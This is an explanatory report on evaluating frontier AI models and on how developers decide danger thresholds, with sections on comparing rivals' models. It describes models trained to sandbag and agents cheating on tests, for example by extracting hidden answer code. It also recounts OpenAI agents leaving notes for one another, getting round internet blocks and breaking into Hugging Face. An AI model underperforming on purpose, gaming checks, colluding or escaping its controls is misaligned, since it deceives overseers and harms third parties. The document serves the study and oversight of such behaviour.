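Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their ability on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. A second team of three or four people had to find the two sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been made. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. An earlier trial used five simpler models.

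| Stage | Sandbagging models caught | Ordinary models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, simpler models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, with training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the final game, the testing team classified one of the five models correctly, then two. Coin flips would have averaged two and a half. Before they could train the models, the testers were confident that only one was fit to deploy, and it was one of the two that were sandbagging. They were also 95% sure that a harmless small model was sandbagging, because the other team had padded it to look larger and it did worse than they expected for its apparent size.

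Training on one correct example worked much better than this record suggests. It brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the testers ran out of time to try it on the tests where the second was underperforming. Improvement after training was poor evidence of sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case. But someone deciding on safeguards often doesn't need to know why a score was low. If a small amount of training raises the score substantially, the higher score is the better estimate of what a determined user could get from the model.

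However, the example must not give away the answer. When the researchers trained models on one winning game of noughts and crosses, most then won nearly every game, because their opponent always played the same moves and the models could repeat that game.

An easier check comes from tests for people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 17 or fewer less than one time in twenty. A score well below 25 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, but their scores did not fall below chance. Instead, the models tended to favour particular answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines that pattern as a warning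 sign of deliberate underperformance, but concedes that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

In all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform. The results show that concealment is possible and hard to detect, but not how often ordinary frontier models do it. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models underperforming on purpose. They add that models which underperform for reasons of their own might resist training better than the models in their experiment did. They had only ten models and one team of testers, so they could not estimate a general detection rate.

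### Scores that are too high

A model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. *Recall not reasoning*, a blog post by the security company Endor Labs, gives the example of a model that fixes a software flaw because it has already seen the published fix. Recall still helps an attacker if the flaw is real, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle flaws that nobody has found yet, which is usually what the tester wants to know. Secret questions such as DualChem's are the best protection, and CAISI suggests that test developers share solutions only on request.

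Cheating is harder to prevent because it happens during the test. CAISI reports that users of a popular coding benchmark found agents looking up later versions of the software in its version history. CAISI also describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which apparent success is a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. A test can therefore become less reliable as models improve.

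In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that the institute had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It had tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on cyber tasks, with 475 runs each according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%, which would be 67 runs. When questioned afterwards, the models said in fewer than half of cases that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning either, so a tester has to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote. CAISI has several AI reviewers read each transcript and rate their confidence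 that cheating occurred. This makes it feasible to check thousands of runs, but the reviewers can also miss cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 or more than 270

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon (*h* in the formula above) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

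| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester leaves out the five cheated tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR has few results on long tasks, so differences like these can move the fitted curve a long way. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

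The standard rule gives a reasonable lower bound on what the model can do without cheating, provided METR caught all the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task never has to attempt a legitimate solution, so 11.3 hours could be well below its real ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software engineering it may never have done. The cheating is also informative, since breaking into a hidden test suite takes some of the same skills as hacking.

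METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is sensible, but the support is weaker than a successful test would have provided, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. To get a better answer, METR would need to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks.

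### What OpenAI did not know about its own agents

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and by the fact that OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use had caught the misbehavior. OpenAI later reported that on 26 June 2026, the date of METR's post, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took control of an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

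There had been signs since May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on that server. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, access the company had meant to block. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to a running ExploitGym evaluation, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. The server went down on 4 July. Staff found the break-in the next day, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found another way out the following day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

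OpenAI had more information about these agents than anyone else, but it still learned what they had done partly by exchanging information with the victim. Much of the trouble was that nobody connected the evidence. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so testing done before a public launch might not have covered it.

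ExploitGym gave agents separate tasks in separate environments, so it could not have measured what they might do by sharing passwords, tools and discoveries, which is how they got into Hugging Face. The agents were also looking for the answers to their tasks, so a high score from these runs would have been poor evidence of skill at the tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The impossible tasks lowered the scores and also gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere.

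The break-in provides evidence of capability that "The Last Ones" does not, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defenders. They contained the attack, but only after agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Other conditions were unusually favourable to the agents, which ran without OpenAI's production safeguards and in some cases had far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product setup could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about propensity in that setup, but it does not mean the underlying capability is smaller.

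Outside confirmation of OpenAI's account is limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings came earlier, in May and June, so the public knows about them mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them.

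### Questions to ask of a reassuring result

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US testing centre, argues in Tech Policy Press that a published evaluation should cover what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. The last is the easiest to omit, and these questions help readers work out how much was not measured.

1. How many tokens and attempts did the model get, and was its score still rising when the test stopped? If it was, the true figure is higher.
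2. Which tools did it have, and did anyone try training it on a few worked examples? If that raised the score, use the higher one.
3. How often did it refuse, and were the safeguards off? A low score made up largely of refusals is evidence about the safeguards.
4. Could the test have registered a stronger model? Look for tasks that the model failed but that a person, or another model, has solved.
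5. Did the model show signs of recognising the test? For a claim about how it behaves, as opposed to what it can do, this may be enough to set the result aside.
6. Had the questions or answers ever been public?
7. Who checked the transcripts for cheating, and what is the score under each way of counting it? If the answers differ as much as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the test has not settled the matter.
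8. Did testers examine the version now in use, and did they let copies of it work together if users can?
9. Who could block or edit the findings? OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information.
10. Has the system, or a close relative, done anything outside a test that its scores would not have led anyone to expect? One confirmed incident of that kind should outweigh a long list of low scores.

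## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

After testers have run and checked their evaluations, the company has to turn the results into a single classification, and the results often conflict. A model might complete one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, make no progress on another, and still alarm the specialists who spent a week with it. The company must still decide whether to classify the model as "High", because that label determines which safeguards it needs. The people deciding compare the results with a written threshold, consider how much better the model might do with more elicitation, and consult experts. Some doubt will remain, so the classification also depends on whether the company treats doubt as a reason to act or waits for proof.

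### Four frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes a *High* capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a *Critical* capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. Models that reach either level need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

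OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No single benchmark comes close to covering this definition. "The Last Ones", for example, has no defenders, so even a perfect score would leave most of the definition untested. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework offers little guidance on which evaluations count. That leaves OpenAI a lot of room for judgement.

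Anthropic used to rely on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards tied to capability thresholds. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy around regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that big capability advances can be vetoed by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body with a say in who sits on the board. He reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

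One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research itself. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Even without such a model, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it saw, or expected to see, AI help double the pace of progress, so that one year brought what would otherwise have taken two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough, since research also depends on computing power.

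The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. The company sets its test alarms below those levels to get an early warning. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a similarly structured framework for Chinese developers, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory tested recent models that month and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

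| | Who decides | Main evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal tests, expert assessments | High: safeguards before release. Critical: during development too |
| Anthropic | Senior executives, board and Trust | Tests, measures of research speed, forecasts | A risk report and planned safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Early-warning tests | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release |
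| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Each developer that adopts the framework | Tests, read against a scenario of harm | Yellow: tighter controls. Red: suspension |

A *safety case* is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An early-warning, or "yellow", line gives a developer something to do while it is still unsure whether a model has crossed the danger threshold. But someone still has to decide whether the model has reached the yellow line, so the same difficulty arises at a lower level of capability.

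### Shown, or not ruled out

A developer can act either when tests show a dangerous capability or when they fail to rule it out. Requiring proof protects users from needless restrictions and gives staff something definite to debate. But most testing faults lower scores, so developers tend to get proof late.

Ruling a capability out is much harder than it sounds. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it, and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes as harmless, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 7%:

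(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

Whether 7% is low enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the harm to expect if it does and the company adds no safeguards, *s* the share of that harm the safeguards would avert, and *C* their cost. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pH*. With them, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H*. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

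*p* > *C* / (*sH*).

Here the company pays for safeguards whether or not the model is dangerous, and the safeguards stop only part of the harm. Classifiers and access controls work more like this than like the earlier choice between releasing and restricting a model, where restriction caused a loss only if the model was harmless.

If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert 80% of a harm of 50 units, they are worth adopting when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. The 7% probability that remains after the reassuring test is nearly three times that. The test would have to detect about nine in ten dangerous models for a reassuring result to bring the probability below 2.5%. A company that waits until it is 90% sure the model is dangerous acts as if the safeguards cost nine-tenths as much as the harm they would avert.

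These results depend heavily on the guess about harm:

| Harm, with safeguards costing 1 | Break-even if 80% averted | Break-even if 20% averted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 1% |

Two officials could agree that there is a 5% chance a model is dangerous and that safeguards would avert 80% of the harm. They could still disagree about what to do if one expects ten times as much harm as the other, and more testing of the model would not settle that disagreement.

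Rare disasters make the average harm even harder to estimate. If the harm would be 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining case, the average is about 110 and the break-even is 1.1%. Someone who planned for the typical case would use 12.5%. Nobody has good data on the rare case, so I would put little weight on any precise break-even for biological weapons. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption people disagree about.

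Taken literally, the phrase "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because no test brings the probability of a dangerous capability to zero. A developer that uses the phrase must therefore have some cut-off in mind, even if it never writes one down. A reader told only that a company cannot rule out a capability does not know whether its experts think the chance is 3% or 40%.

### Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex

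In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer do so. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

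The break-even rule clearly supports this decision, because the potential harm was enormous and classifiers aimed at a narrow set of topics caused most users very little inconvenience. Hong and colleagues' later laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, didn't settle whether the worry was justified. Its results were consistent with both no benefit and a doubling of success, so a company that had waited for proof would still not have had it when the trial ended.

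OpenAI made the same kind of decision about hacking. In December 2025 it began planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In its GPT-5.3-Codex System Card (February 2026), it treated that model as High in cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The case for caution is weaker here than it was for Opus 4, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so restrictions hinder legitimate users more, and because the worst plausible cyberattack would probably do less harm than a pandemic.

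The share of harm averted therefore matters more here, and outsiders have trouble checking it. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on a later model, GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a way round all of them, in six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says that the institute could not properly verify the final version. If safeguards avert 20% of the harm and not 80%, the break-even rises from 2.5% to 10%. A company with weak safeguards should then compare them with other measures, such as restricting access to vetted customers, which cost more but may avert much more harm. It should not treat the higher break-even as a reason to neglect safeguards.

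### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the day before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding few days. OpenAI tightened security, monitored every agentic use of the model, including in training, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Three days after the announcement, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical.

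OpenAI published the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began a limited rollout, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only seven months earlier.

The 25 days of precautions were highly disruptive. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. A short pause causes less disruption than a permanent one but also averts less harm. If disruption and averted harm both grow in proportion to time, the break-even probability stays the same. A temporary measure has the advantage that the company can lift it if better tests lower the probability of danger, but in this case further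 evaluations confirmed the worry.

The case for acting early is also strongest at the Critical level, because the framework calls for safeguards during development. A developer that waited for a final classification would have spent weeks training and using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different OpenAI model, had just shown that a model can do damage before release.

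### Mythos 5

Anthropic's System Card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Yet the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A model might save a competent team months of work on a known weapon without helping it create a new one. Anthropic also intended to keep its ASL-3 safeguards in place across its models, so the model would still have protections despite falling below this threshold. But a yes-or-no threshold discards information that the break-even rule would use. A model just below the line gets the same result as one far below it, even though significant uplift to capable attackers is a serious harm in itself.

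Anthropic's level of confidence also matters. If its experts were 90% confident that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, "not crossed" would fairly summarize their view, but the remaining 10% chance would still justify the stronger safeguards, because the break-even probability is 2.5%. For Opus 4, Anthropic had asked whether it could rule the capability out. If it asked only whether Mythos 5 had probably crossed the threshold, it applied a weaker standard to a much more capable model.

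### A threshold met by forecast

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore did not rely on that conclusion alone. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain judgement, at least when the safeguard takes little enough effort to apply every time.

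Anthropic's August risk report estimated that progress had accelerated by less than the threshold of a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Zinner reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

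METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives a 35% to 40% chance that the true figure is above two. A company that required proof would report that it had not crossed the threshold, whereas one that acted on possibilities would have acted months earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

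On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's research as a whole.

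Using forecasts makes sense when measurements lag. Benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The consequences are also less definite than they were for Astra. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record all critical development activity and to use AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems, but in the filing the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A precautionary classification has little practical value until the company changes what it does. Anthropic settled on its classification before imposing controls, the reverse of OpenAI's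 order.

### Developers who grade themselves

In all of these cases, the company chose the tests, set the threshold, judged its own model and stood to earn more if the model stayed below the threshold. It could also change the threshold. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. In 2023, it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, the policy then in force had high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic responded that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

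On 26 May 2026, two weeks before publishing the Mythos 5 findings, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. Its stated purpose was to track the threat of concern more closely. It then judged that the model had not crossed the revised threshold. OpenAI has also changed its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, but dropped that limit in April 2025 for high-risk models with adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again while deciding how to classify Astra.

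None of this proves bad faith. Companies wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen the models they would apply to, and some edits fix real ambiguities. Anthropic's April 2026 revision clarified that doubling progress meant doubling the growth in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The companies have also made classifications that cost them money. OpenAI rated Astra Critical during the rewrite, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. This is decent evidence that the thresholds influence decisions, though a "Critical" label also advertises how powerful a product is.

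After any change to a threshold's wording, a developer could answer much of the objection with little extra work by judging each new model against both the old and new wording for one round. If the results matched, nobody would need to argue about the developer's motives.

Outside testing, the usual answer to a developer's conflict of interest, can remove that conflict from a judgement without making it much more certain, because outside testers face the same scientific limits as everyone else. Their checks are sometimes useful, as when METR used the company's own numbers to replace "less than a factor of 2" with 1.97. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

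### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model through training and see evidence that pre-release testers never get.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

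The arrangement with METR is much stronger. By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions. METR's investigation of research speed was a separate project that began before the pledge.

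OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In October it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

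Those agreements are useful but limited. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff, and are not checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

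Little of the outside review covers threshold decisions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, comes closest to examining the Mythos 5 judgement, as it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI's initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none of the four organisations is assigned to recheck whether a model is High or Critical. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to doing so, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

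## Testing a rival's released model

METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company, but a government can test a Chinese open-weight model without permission because the developer has already released the weights. Its testers can run the model on any questions, as often as their budget allows, and publish the results without the developer's lawyers reviewing them first. However, they can't ask the developer for help when a score looks odd.

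CAISI has tested several models released by rivals and has described its method in some detail. It gives each model a single capability score, then converts the score into an estimate of how many months the model is behind the US frontier. The score is fairly reliable, but the estimate in months depends on several choices that people who quote it rarely mention.

### A rival's model on one's own servers

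In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers rather than use Z.ai's hosted service, which might have given different results. Running a private copy also keeps secret test questions out of the rival's logs and prevents the rival from substituting a better or worse model during testing.

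A model can score below its real ability if testers configure it badly, for example by cutting off its reasoning too early or compressing its weights too much. CAISI therefore uses the developer's recommended settings and repeats a test whose result the developer has published. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version of the weights, apparently the same one Z.ai serves to its own users, and partly for that reason reproduced two published scores. This check catches gross errors, but it might miss a fault that appears only after the model has worked with tools for hours, since GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions.

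CAISI also commits to its benchmarks in advance. For V4 Pro, it used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were *held-out benchmarks*, whose questions are secret, like DualChem's. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The other was the "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside parties may have seen those questions.

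Every model gets the same simple agent software and the same budget, a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and on CAISI's hacking challenges. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each new token it reads at 23%, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, at 2%. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which a million are new and the rest are its own history reread, uses 830,000 weighted tokens.

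### One score from many answers

To combine all these results, CAISI borrows item response theory, which psychologists developed for grading exam candidates and exam questions together. The chance that system *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ*ᵢ is the system's capability, *δ*ⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the calculation accounts for task difficulty.

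CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)).

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
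|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A given gap in points between two models matters most on tasks that the weaker one usually fails. On easy tasks, a user would hardly notice which model they were using.

The margins of error are 95% intervals. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the 93% in the middle row could be anything from 92% to 95%. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that scored 749 ± 46, is much less certain. The lead is 51 points and the combined margin is 54, so V4 Pro is far more likely to be the stronger model, though the two could be equally capable. Even a 51-point lead is small, since it turns a 50% chance into 57%.

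The formula places models on a single scale from weak to strong, although their strengths vary somewhat by subject. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 finished 199 points ahead overall because it did better at hacking, software and abstract reasoning. For an official worried about network attacks, the hacking results are more useful than the overall score. On CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, V4 Pro solved 32%, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The 32% is partly an estimate, which CAISI calculated from a subset of the challenges using the fitted statistical model.

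### How a score becomes a lag

The *capability lag* is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other doing so. To measure V4 Pro's lag, an evaluator finds when American models reached its score. CAISI found that V4 Pro's score matched GPT-5's, which gives the eight-month lag, compared with two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

By a rough calculation, little of this disagreement comes from chance. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks, while changing the benchmarks moved the estimated lag by six months. The margin of error therefore covers only a small part of the uncertainty, and quoting "eight months" give or take a few weeks is much too confident.

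Even when the scores are agreed, the estimated lag between rivals' models depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat, but five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not beat.

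CAISI also draws a straight line through the scores of successive frontier models, meaning models that beat every earlier one from their country. The line smooths out jumps between individual releases but can hide a real change of pace. The pace may have changed in CAISI's data, where the frontier score rose about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then 261 points in under three months. When the leader speeds up, the gap in points can widen a lot before the lag in months changes.

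All these figures give the age of the American model that the rival has now matched. Someone preparing defences needs a forecast of how long the rival will take to match today's best model. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for Kimi K3 using Epoch AI's method. The first was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But on the existing trend, Chinese models would not reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The calculation relies on a provisional score for Kimi K3 and a converted score for Mythos Preview, so the exact dates are unreliable, but the difference between five months and 11 is still large enough to matter for planning.

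### Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, CAISI listed the model's scores beside those of other models but did not state how many months behind it was.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 86.2% |
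| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5% | 65.6% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 40.0% |

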